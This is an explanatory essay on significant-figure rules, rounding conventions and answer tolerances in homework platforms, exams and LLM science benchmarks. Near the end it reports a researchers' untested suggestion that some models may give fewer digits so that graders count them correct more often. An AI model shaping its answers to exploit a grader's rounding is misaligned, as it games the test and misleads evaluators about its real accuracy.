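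Mulliss, in a web page for science teachers, describes research that tested the multiplication rule with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random numbers. The rule gave the minimum number of figures needed to preserve precision only 46.4% of the time. It kept too few figures, and so lost precision, 53.5% of the time. An alternative rule never lost precision in the tests, and the researchers proposed it as the new standard.

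The percentages depend on what counts as a loss and on which calculations the simulation includes, so they don't show how often students' answers would fail. For a single multiplication, we can calculate exactly when rounding adds more error than the uncertainty in the inputs does.

Take two numbers with the same number of figures and ignore their powers of ten, which leaves a and b, each at least 1 and less than 10. Let h be half a unit in the last place. The worst-case relative error from the inputs is

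h/a + h/b = h(a + b)/ab

If ab is below 10, rounding the product changes it by at most h/ab, which is always smaller than the input error. If ab is 10 or more, the product gains a digit before the decimal point, and rounding can change it by up to 10h/ab, which is larger than the input error whenever a + b is less than 10.

When a and b are each rounded to one decimal place, their rounding errors can change the product by about 0.05(a + b). Rounding a product between 10 and 100 to two significant figures can change it by up to 0.5, so the significant-figure rule is too coarse when a + b is less than 10. For 3.4 × 4.1 = 13.94, the sum is 7.5, and rounding the product can change it by 3.6%, compared with 2.7% from the inputs. For 9.8 × 8.7 = 85.26, the sum is 18.5, and rounding the product is the smaller source of error.

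Keeping one more figure than the rule allows always solves this problem. A number with n figures is uncertain by more than 0.5 × 10⁻ⁿ of its value, because its coefficient in scientific notation is less than 10. Rounding a result to n + 1 figures changes it by at most 0.5 × 10⁻ⁿ of its value, so the rounding error is smaller than the number's uncertainty. In the rectangle problem, the extra figure gives 12.5, which differs from the unrounded answer by 0.4%.

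The addition rule is less prone to this problem because rounding a sum to the coarsest column changes it by at most half a unit in that column, and at least one input is already that uncertain. The rule can still understate the uncertainty of a long sum. If 100 numbers are each uncertain by up to 0.05, their total could be wrong by as much as 5, but the rule gives a result rounded to the nearest 0.1.

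Zhou and Gall (1998), in *A Closer Look at the Treatment of Approximate Numbers in Technical Mathematics*, conclude that significant-figure rules are only rules of thumb and that the way textbooks present them can mislead. The calculations above support this. The rules give a rough idea of how many figures are worth writing, but they are an unreliable limit on how many a student may keep.

### Guard digits

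Guard digits are extra digits a solver carries to keep rounding error small compared with the other uncertainties. They matter most in the middle of a calculation, where rounding the weight of the lifted mass to 25 N changed the result from 294 J to 300 J. Under ASTM's 1990 edition, laboratories should therefore round only the final result.

Denker and Smith recommend keeping at least one guard digit beyond what the rules allow, even in final answers, because one person's result is often another's input. A student can underline the last "significant" digit and write the guard digits after it, which keeps the information the rules try to convey.

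Their main example is a calculation of the amount of gas in a bottle. A pressure of 97.6 kPa, a volume of 1.216 L and a temperature of 294 K give 0.04855 mol. They argue that students who used significant figures to represent uncertainty would have to round the inputs to 98 kPa, 1.22 L and 290 K, which gives 0.050 mol. That is 3.0% too high and would fail a 2% tolerance.

Much of the error comes from rounding the inputs before the calculation, especially the temperature. A student who used the readings as written and rounded only the result to three figures would get 0.0486 mol, which is 0.1% high. The example is therefore a stronger argument against early rounding than against the multiplication rule.

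In another example, a tank has a circumference of 3,000 ± 3 inches, so its radius is 477.46 ± 0.48 inches. Rounding the radius to 477 changes it by almost as much as the uncertainty. That could matter to an engineer combining this measurement with others, but the change is only 0.1%, so a grader with a 1% tolerance would accept either answer.

### Rounding a final 5

Solvers who agree on the number of figures may still round differently when the part they drop is exactly half a unit in the last place kept. Rounding half up turns 2.5 into 3 and 3.5 into 4. Rounding half to even chooses the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The two methods agree in all other cases, so both round 2.501 to 3.

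Rounding half up biases results upward because the digits 1 to 4 lower a number when dropped and 5 to 9 raise it, while dropping a 0 changes nothing. Midden (1997), in *Rounding Numbers*, argued for rounding half to even in reply to an earlier article in the same journal that had recommended always rounding 5 up. Midden objected that the errors accumulate in averages. The numbers 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 average 2. Rounding them half up gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5, while rounding half to even gives 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.

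Rounding half up introduces little bias in practice. If one digit is dropped and all ten digits are equally likely, it raises the average by 0.05 of a unit in the last place kept. If two digits are dropped, this falls to 0.005. ASTM's 2022 edition uses half to even but notes that not all software does, and that the choice makes a negligible difference in calculations carried to many digits.

Rounding in stages can cause larger errors. ASTM's 1990 edition gives the example of a strength of 89,490 psi (pounds per square inch), which is 89,000 to the nearest thousand. Rounding it first to 89,500 and then to the nearest thousand gives 90,000.

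### Comparing with a limit before or after rounding

A manufacturer that tests a product against a specification has to decide whether to round the measurement first. ASTM standard E29 describes both options. Under the absolute method, the tester compares the unrounded value with the limit. Under the rounding method, the tester first rounds the value to the last place in the limit, or to another stated place.

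Fortini (2023), who chairs ASTM's committee on quality and statistics, gives the example of a material that must stretch by at least 2% before it breaks. A sample that stretches by 1.8% fails under the absolute method but passes under the rounding method, because 1.8% rounds to 2%. Rounding effectively moves the limit by half the rounding unit, so any value above 1.5% passes when results are rounded to whole percentages. Writing the limit as 2.0% would reduce this extra room by a factor of ten.

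The tie-breaking rule can also decide whether a sample passes. One of ASTM's 1990 examples sets a minimum of 57% nickel, with results rounded to the nearest whole percentage. A result of 56.5% rounds to 56% under half to even, so the sample fails. Burgess (2013), in *Rounding Results for Comparison with Specification*, explains that the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, rounds a 5 up. Under that rule, the same result would round to 57% and the sample would pass.

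ASTM doesn't treat either the absolute method or the rounding method as correct for every purpose. Its 2022 edition states that a bare limit such as "2.50 in. max" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. Fortini says that when a specification doesn't name a method, people usually apply the absolute method to mechanical dimensions and the rounding method to chemical composition and strength.

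A tolerance of "1%" has the same ambiguity. In the lifted-mass problem, the student who rounded 294.3 J to 290 J is 1.46% low. A grader who compares 1.46% directly with 1% rejects the answer, while one who first rounds to the nearest whole percent gets 1% and accepts it. The second grader is using a tolerance of about 1.5%. Graders can avoid the problem by writing the tolerance as a formula and comparing the unrounded difference with it.

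## Tolerances in coursework platforms and examinations

Coursework platforms are websites that set homework and grade it automatically. They commonly allow a tolerance of 2% or 3%, but they measure it from different reference answers and have different rules about significant figures. These differences can matter more than the choice between 2% and 3%. Examiners more often use a separate accepted range for each question, and many can also read the student's working.

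### The rules of four platforms

Smartwork, W. W. Norton's homework system, accepts any answer within 2% on most questions, however many significant figures the student enters, according to Norton's *Numeric Entry Question Type*. Some questions have a larger tolerance. If a question does grade significant figures, its directions state this.

Expert TA's *Significant Figures & Numeric Answer Guidelines* describes a more lenient rule, under which an answer passes if it is within 3% of the correct answer or correct to at least two significant figures. Rounding to two figures can change a number by more than 3% only if its leading digits are below about 1.67, so the two-figure option matters for correctly rounded answers only in that range. For example, a student who rounds 1.25 to 1.3 is 4% high but still passes.

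Expert TA doesn't define "correct to two significant figures". In its worked example, the correct answer is 0.7653, which rounds to 0.77, but Expert TA counts 0.76 as correct to two figures.

Pearson's Mastering rounds the reference answer before applying the tolerance. Pearson's *Significant figures and grading tolerance* gives the defaults as three significant figures and 2%. Mastering doesn't grade the number of figures in the student's answer. For a rounded reference c and a tolerance τ, it accepts answers between

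c(1 − τ) and c/(1 − τ)

This is the same as making the tolerance a percentage of the larger of the two numbers. If c is 13 and τ is 3%, the accepted range is 12.61 to 13.40. A student whose answer is outside that range but within the tolerance of the unrounded value gets a message to check the rounding and can try again without losing points.

WebAssign, from the publisher Cengage, can check an answer's number of significant figures as well as its value. Cengage's *Significant Figures* says that instructors can let the last significant digit be off by 0 to 9 units. They can also give partial credit for an answer with too many significant figures, but not for one with too few. The University of Washington's *Significant Figures on WebAssign*, a guide for students, gives the usual tolerance as 2% when WebAssign doesn't check significant figures and one unit in the last digit when it does.

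An allowance set in units of the last significant digit can be strict or loose as a percentage of the answer. In Cengage's examples, an allowance of two units accepts 3,900 to 4,300 for a reference answer of 4,100, which is almost 5% either way. For a reference answer of 12.28, it accepts 12.26 to 12.30, which is less than 0.2% either way. Adding a zero to an accepted answer can also cause it to be rejected, because the extra digit tightens the tolerance. In an example from the University of Washington, WebAssign accepts 0.03 for a reference answer of 0.028 but rejects 0.030.

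### One problem on all four platforms

The 9.8 m by 1.28 m rectangle has an area of 12.544 m², which rounds to 13 m² under the multiplication rule. The table below applies each platform's rule to five answers. Mastering has two columns because the question's author can round the reference answer to 13 or leave the default of three figures, which gives 12.5. Norton doesn't specify whether Smartwork measures its 2% tolerance from the rounded or the unrounded answer, so the table uses the unrounded one.

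| Answer | Smartwork (2%) | Expert TA (3% or two figures) | Mastering (reference 13, 2%) | Mastering (reference 12.5, 2%) | WebAssign (two figures, last digit ±1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.544, every digit copied | pass | pass | fail, no penalty | pass | fail |
| 12.5, rounded to three figures | pass | pass | fail, no penalty | pass | fail |
| 13, rounded by the rule | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
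| 12, cut off instead of rounded | fail | unclear | fail | fail | pass |
| 12.936, width misread as 1.32 m | fail | unclear | pass | fail | fail |

Each of the five answers passes under at least one of these rules and fails under another. Changing the tolerance from 2% to 3% would not change any result for Smartwork or Mastering. The results depend more on whether the platform rounds the reference answer and whether it counts significant figures.

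The two unclear results depend on how Expert TA compares significant figures. If it rounds both numbers to two figures, 12.936 passes and 12 fails. If it truncates them instead, both answers pass.

Mastering gives its strangest results when the reference answer is 13, because it rejects the exact product and accepts the answer from the student who misread the width. Pearson's own worked example has the same problem. The exact answer is 8.4 × 1.5 = 12.6, which rounds to 13 at the two significant figures the author has set, and the tolerance is 3%. Mastering marks 12.6 incorrect, without a penalty, and marks 13.39 correct, although it is 6% too high.

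Pearson warns that too few figures combined with too tight a tolerance can frustrate students, and offers a formula for matching them:

number of figures = 1 + ⌈−log₁₀ τ⌉

The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". For a tolerance of 2% or 3%, the formula gives three figures. A two-figure reference would need a tolerance of at least 10%, so Pearson's worked example doesn't follow the formula. For the rectangle, a 10% tolerance around 13 would accept the exact product, but also every other answer in the table.

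The homework system for a circuits course at the University of Rhode Island rounds each reference answer to three significant figures and then allows a difference of only about 0.1%, according to the university's *Notes on 3 Significant Figures*. Students whose answers are "only close (within 5%)" get a message saying so and a stiff penalty.

Under this rule, the reference for the rectangle is 12.5 and the accepted range is about 12.49 to 12.51. The exact product, 12.544, is therefore only "close", as are 12, 13 and 12.936. Students have more freedom to enter extra digits when the answer begins with a larger digit, because rounding then changes it by a smaller percentage. If the unrounded answer is 6.0449, the reference is 6.04, and a student who enters all five digits passes because the entry is within 0.08% of the reference.

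How much a false rejection matters depends on the penalty. A Mastering student who enters 12.544 when the reference is 13 loses only some time, but the Rhode Island student loses credit for an answer that is more accurate than the reference.

### The reasons platforms give

The platforms justify their tolerances mainly as an allowance for rounding. Norton tells students to keep at least five significant figures in intermediate steps when the final answer needs three, because rounding at every step can take the result outside the 2% range. Expert TA gives the example (22.75 × cos 19° − 8.5)/17, in which the product is 21.51. A student who truncates it to 21 gets 0.74, which is 3.3% too low and is marked wrong.

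Pearson's *Grading tolerance and significant figures*, a page for students, gives similar advice. The University of Washington suggests assuming that every tolerance is 1%. The usual default is 2%, but the more cautious assumption protects students on questions with stricter settings.

Physics LE's *Problem Design Features*, the instructor guide for a physics homework system, says that experience shows a universal tolerance is "not a good approach" and that several considerations matter, but it doesn't list them. The designers set the tolerance separately for each problem, usually at 2%, and instructors can't change it.

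Some problems need their own tolerance. When the correct answer is a particle speed of 0.9997 times the speed of light, Pearson recommends asking for four significant figures and tightening the tolerance. The default 2% would accept 0.98 and also 1.01, which is faster than light.

Physics LE also asks students to correct the number of significant figures before it grades the value. A student who rounds 1.25 kg to 1.3 kg would fail because the answer is 4% high, but the prompt lets the student enter 1.25 kg before grading. This prevents some false rejections without loosening the tolerance.

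A 2% tolerance can also determine which conventions are accepted, sometimes unintentionally. Physics LE uses g = 9.80 m/s² and points out that students can use 9.81 instead, since the difference is only 0.1%. A student who uses 10 m/s² gets 300 J for the lifted mass, which is 2.04% above Physics LE's reference of 294 J and just fails. The same answer would pass if the reference used 9.81 m/s².

Rounding explains why graders need some tolerance, but not why it should be 2% or 3%. Rounding a final answer to three figures requires only 0.5%, and the rest allows for an estimated amount of rounding in intermediate steps. Platforms and instructors commonly accept 2% in practice, but that doesn't show it separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than 1% or 4% would. To test this, a platform would have to read students' working for answers near the limit and count how many were right on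 each side.

### Examinations marked by people

Examiners for the American Advanced Placement (AP) physics exams have been fairly lenient about rounding and constants. College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2017), the scoring guidelines for one of these exams, states that g = 10 m/s² is "of course also acceptable". Two to four significant figures are generally fine, though students can lose credit for giving too many. Students typically get full credit if their answers differ from the published one because they rounded in intermediate steps.

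The guidelines make an exception when rounding destroys the result. For example, subtracting 20.278 from 20.295 gives 0.017, but a student who first rounds both numbers to three figures gets zero and may lose credit. College Board (2018) repeated these notes for Physics C, another course in the series.

College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2025) sets a range for an individual question, though it doesn't include the general notes. Students draw a line through plotted data and use its slope to find a mass. The sample answer is 1.0 kg, and any answer from 0.90 to 1.15 kg (10% below to 15% above) earns the point, presumably because reasonable lines can have different slopes. Students don't see the range during the exam.

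AP Chemistry is stricter about significant figures, but only in a designated place. In College Board's *AP Chemistry 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), one of the 46 points for written answers requires the correct number of figures. The question asks for the heat absorbed by water:

100.1 × 4.18 × (22.38 − 22.00) = 159.0 J

The temperature difference of 0.38 has two figures, so the required answer is 160 J. A student who writes 159 J loses the point, even though 159 J is closer to the calculated value. ChemEd X's *Using Information from the 2022 AP Chemistry Reading to Improve Exam Performance* describes a similar question that required three figures. Students who answered 0.27 g or 0.2723 g didn't get the point.

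On other questions, the chemistry examiners accept a range. For an acid's pKₐ, a logarithmic measure of its strength, the 2025 answer is 4.1 and the accepted range is 4.0 to 4.3. The acid constant is 10⁻ᵖᴷᵃ, so a difference of 0.3 in pKₐ changes the constant by a factor of two.

Under the British examination board AQA's *A-level Physics Paper 3 Section A Mark scheme* (2023), up to two marks in the non-practical sections of a paper may depend on significant figures. Questions that carry such a mark must ask for "an appropriate number of significant figures". Examiners normally accept the number of figures in the least precise input, or one fewer. A student can earn the mark even if the calculation is wrong.

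The numerical ranges appear only in the mark scheme, and some allow partial credit. One question asks for the rate of change of a voltage, with an expected answer of 1.572 V/s. Answers from 1.50 to 1.65 earn two marks, and other answers between 1.40 and 1.75 earn one. An answer 8% too high therefore gets half the credit, so the choice of limit matters less than it would if answers could only pass or fail.

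Another AQA question shows why examiners sometimes need to list acceptable answers. Students calculate the initial speed of a falling ball from photographs taken with a light that flashes 31 times a second. The ball falls for about 17 flashes, which gives 0.14 m/s. Students who round the time to three or two significant figures get 0.15 or 0.13 m/s, and the mark scheme accepts both. It also allows a count of 16 or 18 flashes, so answers of 0.48 or −0.17 m/s can earn full marks if the working supports them. A percentage tolerance wide enough to include all these answers would accept almost any small speed.

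AQA's examiners penalise poor rounding. According to AQA's *Report on the Examination* (2024) for the next year's version of this paper, some students lost marks by rounding in the middle of a calculation, and examiners rejected final answers with more than four figures. AQA's *Report on the Examination* (2024) for Paper 2 describes one of the three marks on a difficult question, awarded for the number of figures, as easily accessible.

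International olympiads for school students deduct a small fixed number of points instead. The International Physics Olympiad's *Marking rules* deduct 0.1 points from each numerical answer with the wrong number of significant digits, the same as for a minor mathematical mistake. The marking scheme of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics (IOAA, 2023) deducts 0.5 points for too few or too many figures, and the same for missing units. IOAA's *Theory Instructions* (2025) warn candidates that they may lose marks for an improper number of digits, but don't define "improper" or state how many marks.

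### Ranges in Indian entrance examinations

Computers mark the numerical answers in two large Indian entrance exams, GATE for postgraduate engineering courses and JEE Advanced for undergraduate places at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). Because no one reads the working, the mark depends only on whether the answer falls within the accepted range.

GATE (2022), the official answer key for electrical engineering, has 22 numerical questions. Five of them accept a single value, such as 48, and 15 accept a range. The ranges vary in relative width. One runs from 3,170 to 3,190, or 0.3% either side of the midpoint, and another from 0.43 to 0.47, or 4.4% either side.

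Each of the other two questions has two separate ranges. One accepts 188 to 192 or 198 to 202, so 195 fails. The key doesn't include reasons for any of the ranges.

Candidates see much less information. GATE Overflow, a discussion site, reproduces a 2024 question that requires an answer "rounded off to two decimal places" and gives no accepted range. Candidates can object to the official answers for 500 rupees per question before the final key appears, according to Careers360's *GATE 2025 Answer Key Challenge*.

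The question paper for JEE (Advanced) (2025) also leaves out the range. It tells candidates to truncate or round to two decimal places if the answer has more, and gives full marks only for the correct value. Since candidates may do either, at least two answers can be correct. For example, 11.3678 becomes 11.36 if truncated and 11.37 if rounded.

### The 2018 dispute over JEE Advanced

In 2018, a similar instruction led to litigation. The JEE Advanced paper on 20 May required answers truncated or rounded to the second decimal place, with 7.00 among the examples. The next day, IIT Kanpur, which ran the exam, clarified that the computer would compare the value of each answer with a range where applicable. NDTV's *JEE Advanced 2018* (2018) reported that candidates could enter 11, 11.0 or 11.00 if the answer was 11, and that anything from 10.99 to 11.01 could also count as correct.

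Some candidates objected that the IITs had changed the rules after the exam. *Anurag Mithilesh Jha vs Organizing Chairman Joint Entrance* (Justice Thaker, 2018), a Gujarat High Court judgment, records the arguments on both sides. The candidates argued that entering 2 instead of 2.00 broke the instructions, and that accepting a range of values gave approximate answers the same credit as exact ones. The numerical questions carried 144 of the 360 marks, so the outcome could affect many rankings.

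The IITs replied that the original instruction already implied a range, because truncating and rounding can give different results. They also argued that 2, 2.0 and 2.00 are the same number. About 100 subject experts had discussed the questions before the first key came out, and about 75 considered the candidates' objections to it. Of the more than 155,000 candidates, 212 challenged the answers to numerical questions. The IITs then published revised keys, but the judgment doesn't identify any range they changed.

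In June, The Hindu (2018) reported that the Madras High Court had temporarily stopped the IITs from grading under the clarification. The IITs said they then graded according to the original instructions, which they considered equivalent. In July, a judge in Madras ordered them to redo the rankings. According to The Hindu, the order placed candidates who had entered 7.00 above those who had entered 7.0, followed by those who had entered 7. The judge accepted that there was no difference between 7 and 7.00 but wanted to give preference to candidates who had followed the instructions exactly.

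The order made no mathematical sense as a way to rank knowledge of physics or chemistry. The blogger dsanghi (2018) argued that it also misread the instruction, since truncating or rounding the integer 2 leaves it as 2. In response to the order, the national body that allocates college places suspended its work, according to Careers360's *JoSAA puts further seat allotment on hold following Madras High Court Order* (2018). Two other judges of the same court soon put the order on hold. The Hindu (2018) reported that they considered it unwarranted because the candidate who brought the case already had a place at IIT Kanpur.

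Thaker declined to take up the Gujarat case because the candidates hadn't shown that the clarification actually harmed them. He didn't decide whether it had changed the rules, nor did he settle the candidates' complaint that the ranges were "not based on any recognized statistical or mathematical model".

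## Tolerances in published benchmarks and the reasons given

Researchers who publish a benchmark normally describe how they graded the answers, so their tolerances are easy to compare. Both the tolerances and the reasons for them vary widely. Some researchers follow custom, others cite the uncertainty of the reference answer, differences between sound methods or engineering judgement, and some give no reason.

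### SciBench's 5%

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of college-level science for language models, first appeared in 2023. It uses 869 problems from ten textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and accepts any answer within 5% of the reference answer. The main text doesn't explain why 5% was chosen.

One of their examples shows how poorly a single percentage can fit an individual problem. It asks for the ratio of the energy a hot body radiates at 450 nm to the energy it radiates at 700 nm, at a temperature of 298 K:

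ratio = (700/450)⁵ × (e^68.97 − 1)/(e^107.29 − 1)

The reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. The result is very sensitive to rounding because the exponents are so large:

| Exponents | Ratio | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| not rounded | 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0% low |
| rounded to four figures | 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.1% low |
| rounded to three figures | 2.86 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36% high |

A solver who uses the right method but rounds the exponents to three figures fails by a wide margin. A tolerance of 0.5% would reject even the unrounded calculation, because the reference answer is about 1% too high.

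Wang and colleagues also round reference answers to three decimal places. When an answer is small, the rounding error can use up the whole tolerance. For example, 0.0064 is rounded to 0.006, which makes a submitted answer of 0.0064 appear 6.7% too high. They avoid this for answers in scientific notation by treating the power of ten as part of the unit, so 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m has the value 2.2.

The tolerance may have mattered less when SciBench came out than it does now, because the best model then averaged 43% and many of its errors were probably large. GPT-4's two published answers to the radiation problem, 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 3.95 × 10³³, fail at any sensible tolerance.

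### Seven benchmarks compared

Two benchmarks use more elaborate rules. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on wireless engineering and gives partial credit to answers that are slightly off. *MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can solve materials science problems that depend on reading a figure. The table compares their rules with those of SciBench and four benchmarks from earlier sections.

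| Benchmark | Field | Rule for numerical answers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | college science and mathematics | within 5% | none in the main text |
| PhysMent | simulated physics scenes | within 5%, plus a small absolute allowance | the absolute part covers reference answers of zero |
| ThermoQA | engineering thermodynamics | within 2% or 0.5, whichever is more lenient; 0.02 for dimensionless quantities | custom, and uncertainty of the reference |
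| SpatialBench | location of gene activity in tissue | an absolute tolerance for each question | variation among sound analyses |
| scBench | gene activity in single cells | limits set for each question, which may be unequal or one-sided | variation among sound methods |
| WirelessBench | wireless engineering | full credit within 1%, 0.9 within 5%, 0.7 within 10% | engineering judgement |
| MaterialFigBENCH | materials science | a range for values read from a figure; otherwise the exact answer with suitable digits | uncertainty in reading the figure |

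The same reason can lead to very different tolerances. SpatialBench and scBench come from the same research group, but the tolerance is 0.004% of the reference for the cell count in SpatialBench and 17% for the cluster count in scBench.

### Custom and the uncertainty of the reference

Düzkar gives two reasons for ThermoQA's 2% tolerance. It matches standard practice in engineering homework, for which he cites a thermodynamics textbook, and it is larger than the uncertainty of the reference answers, which is below 0.1% for water.

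The first reason accurately describes custom, since 2% is a common default on homework platforms. But those platforms justify it mainly as an allowance for students who round in intermediate steps. Many of ThermoQA's questions only require a property of a fluid at a given temperature and pressure, so there may be little intermediate rounding to allow for. A single calculation in other questions can have up to 60 graded steps, and the same 2% applies to most of those steps.

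Errors can also grow between those steps. Düzkar notes that a 2% error in the enthalpy of the steam entering a turbine can become a 10% error in plant efficiency. The work a turbine extracts from each kilogram of steam is the inlet enthalpy minus the outlet enthalpy. Suppose these are 3,200 and 2,200 kJ/kg, so the work is 1,000 kJ/kg. A solver whose inlet value is 2% too high gets 1,064 kJ/kg. The inlet value passes, but the work is 6.4% too high and fails, even though the solver made no further mistake.

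The second reason sets a lower limit on the tolerance. If the reference could be wrong by 0.1%, a tolerance of 0.05% might reject an answer that is closer to the truth than the reference. But 0.2%, 1% and 5% all satisfy this condition just as well as 2%.

An upper limit would have to come from the mistakes the grader wants to catch. Düzkar found that when models calculate the work a compressor needs, they often multiply the ideal work by the efficiency instead of dividing by it. At an efficiency of 0.85, this gives an answer 28% too low. Any tolerance between 0.1% and 28% would allow for the uncertainty of the reference and still catch this mistake. Catching smaller mistakes would require a lower upper limit, but a grader would have to decide which ones matter.

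The 0.1% figure also does not include differences in convention. Düzkar's software for fluid properties gives enthalpies for air that differ from the textbook values by about 126 kJ/kg, which is about 40% of the textbook value at room temperature (about 300 kJ/kg). He therefore calculated the reference answers for air from a formula that matches the textbook. Each question about the benchmark's refrigerant states the zero point for enthalpy.

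### Variation among sound methods and readings

Workman and colleagues set scBench's tolerances by running each analysis with several valid methods and settings to see how much the answers vary. They allow more variation when a question states only a goal, such as filtering out low-quality cells, than when it names the method. If the original study doesn't report a setting, they use a standard default and widen the tolerance.

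They then run additional valid methods to check whether a tolerance is too narrow, and try to answer from general knowledge of biology, without analysing the data, to check whether it is so wide that a guess would pass. They revise or remove questions that fail either check.

The software behind scBench also allows unequal limits above and below the reference answer, which is useful when sound methods tend to differ from it in one direction. If the reference is 10,000 cells and other sound methods give 9,000 to 10,200, limits of 1,000 below and 200 above would accept all of them. A symmetric tolerance of 1,000 would also accept 11,000, which none of the methods produced. But the examples in the paper all use symmetric or one-sided limits.

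Even a tolerance set this way can fail to check what a question is meant to test. In one scBench question, an agent estimates the share of each cell type in a blood sample, and every estimate must be within 5 percentage points of the reference. Workman and colleagues say that requiring every cell type to pass prevents agents from ignoring rare ones. But the reference values are 5.0% for natural killer cells and 0.7% for dendritic cells, so an agent could report 0% for both and still pass. A relative tolerance for the rare types would prevent this.

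*SpatialBench* lists an absolute tolerance for each numerical question, from less than 0.1 to 6,265. It calls them "conservative" and meant to avoid penalising scientifically equivalent answers. A figure as specific as 6,265 could be a measured gap between two methods or a fixed percentage of the reference answer. The list doesn't include the reference answers, so readers can't tell which, or how strict each tolerance is.

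Yoshitake and colleagues give the clearest derivation of a tolerance in this group. One of their problems shows how quickly atoms of one metal spread through another at different temperatures, as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Solvers read two points from the line and calculate two quantities. The experts judged that each vertical reading could reasonably vary by 0.1, and worked out how far this would move the answers:

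| Quantity | Accepted range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Activation energy | 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol | about 3% either side of the middle |
| Pre-exponential factor | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s | the highest value is over four times the lowest |

The activation energy depends on the slope of the line, and the second quantity depends on extending the line far beyond the plotted data, so no single percentage would suit both. A 5% tolerance would be reasonable for the activation energy but would reject most of the acceptable values for the second quantity.

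The ranges still depend on careful arithmetic. With the standard gas constant, the same readings give activation energies from 185.1 to 197.8 kJ/mol, a range slightly lower than the published one. A solver whose readings fall at one end of what the experts allow would get 185.1 kJ/mol and fail.

Separate ranges can also accept answers that contradict each other. In another problem, an alloy containing 30% metal B by weight is heated until half its mass is solid and half is liquid. Solvers estimate the percentage of metal B in each half, and the accepted ranges are 15 to 17% for the solid and 41 to 44% for the liquid. Because the halves have equal mass, the two percentages must average 30%. However, 15% and 41% both pass, and they average 28%. The grader could prevent this by also checking the average.

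### Partial credit for close answers

Tong and colleagues avoid a single limit between right and wrong. For an answer whose relative error is e, the credit is:

| Relative error | Credit |
|---|---|
| e ≤ 1% | 1.0 |
| 1% < e ≤ 5% | 0.9 |
| 5% < e ≤ 10% | 0.7 |
| e > 10% | 0 |

Tong and colleagues argue that an error of 0.5% in a network's data rate makes no practical difference, while confusing two units of power can cause a loss of coverage. That supports treating small and large errors differently, but it doesn't explain why the limits are 1%, 5% and 10%. They call these thresholds "engineering heuristics" and plan to test how much the results depend on them.

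Partial credit reduces the marks lost to a false rejection. In the lifted-mass problem, the student who rounded to 290 J and the one who took g as 10 m/s² would each get 0.9, whereas both would fail under a 1% tolerance. However, the student who miscopied the mass and got 306 J would also get 0.9.

The 10% limit matters most, because an answer just inside it gets 0.7 and one just outside gets nothing. Crossing the 1% limit costs only 0.1. For predictions of a phone user's position, Tong and colleagues use a formula without sudden drops. If the prediction is d metres from the reference position, the credit is

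1 − (d/20)^1.2

with a minimum of zero. An error of 5 m gets 0.81 and one of 10 m gets 0.56. The 20 m limit has a practical basis, since they relate it to the radius of a small network cell. They chose the exponent of 1.2 empirically.

They also give no credit when the power of ten in the answer differs from that in the reference. For numbers in the same unit, this check can only cause false rejections, because an answer ten times too large or too small is already more than 10% off and gets no credit. The check changes the result only when two close numbers have different powers of ten. Applied as written, it would give no credit for 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ when the reference is 1.00 × 10⁻³, although the two differ by only 0.1%.

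Partial credit can also change which system scores higher. With a strict limit of 0.1%, the language model GPT-4o averages 51.8% and ADAS, a method for designing AI agents automatically, averages 52.1%. Under the graded rule, GPT-4o leads 68.0% to 62.3%. The paper's ranking puts GPT-4o ahead under both rules, which contradicts its scores for the strict limit.

### Grading the number of digits

When a problem in MaterialFigBENCH can be solved from values printed in the figure, Yoshitake and colleagues accept only the exact answer and also judge whether it has a suitable number of digits. One problem asks for the greatest load that a metal rod 12.8 mm in diameter can support. Multiplying the metal's strength by the rod's cross-sectional area gives

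450 N/mm² × 128.7 mm² = 57,915 N

GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 N. The researchers accepted this because it can be rounded to three significant figures. GPT-o1 and GPT-5 answered with two figures, such as 58 kN, and failed every time.

Yet 58 kN is only 0.15% higher than 57,915 N, so it would pass every percentage tolerance in the table of benchmarks. The last two digits of 57,915 are also unreliable, because they come from rounding the area to 128.7 mm². Without that rounding, the load is 57,906 N. The answer may not call for three figures either, since the final zero in 450 may not be significant.

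Excessive rounding also led to wrong answers on three other problems, which no model solved. With the rod problem, that makes 4 of the benchmark's 137 problems, or about 3%. The most accurate version of ChatGPT in the study scored 55.5%, and the next best scored 48.2%. The digit rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

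Yoshitake and colleagues suggest that some models may report fewer digits to appear correct more often. This could work if a grader rounds the reference to the same number of digits as the answer. An answer of 58 kN would then match any reference from 57.5 to 58.5 kN, while 57.9 kN would match only those from 57.85 to 57.95 kN. A fixed percentage tolerance gives no such advantage.

The study doesn't test this explanation. The models may have followed the common habit of writing 58 kN, because the question specifies the unit but not the number of digits. One test would be to repeat the question and ask for three significant figures. If the models then answered 57.9 kN, the missing instruction would be the more likely cause.

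The benchmark's strictness about digits is also hard to reconcile with its rule for ranges. Yoshitake and colleagues accept a model's range if it overlaps the correct one, so 270 to 300 passes when the correct range is 250 to 275. Taken literally, the rule would also accept 0 to 1,000, which is far less precise than an answer with two significant figures.

There is a reasonable case for grading digits, because an engineer who receives a heavily rounded number can't recover the lost precision. But calculating a load and reporting it to a suitable number of digits are separate skills. Examiners usually separate them by deducting only a small part of the marks for an unsuitable number of digits. A benchmark could also separate them by grading the value with a tolerance and reporting another score for digits.

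### Reasons that may have followed the choice

Published papers show which tolerances researchers used and how they defended them, but rarely how they chose them. For example, a reader can't tell from Düzkar's paper whether he compared 2% with the uncertainty of the reference answers before choosing it, or started with the familiar 2% and then noticed that it was large enough.

Tolerances justified by custom are especially hard to assess. If benchmark designers copy a 2% tolerance from homework platforms, and later designers copy it from those benchmarks, it will become more common without anyone having tested it.

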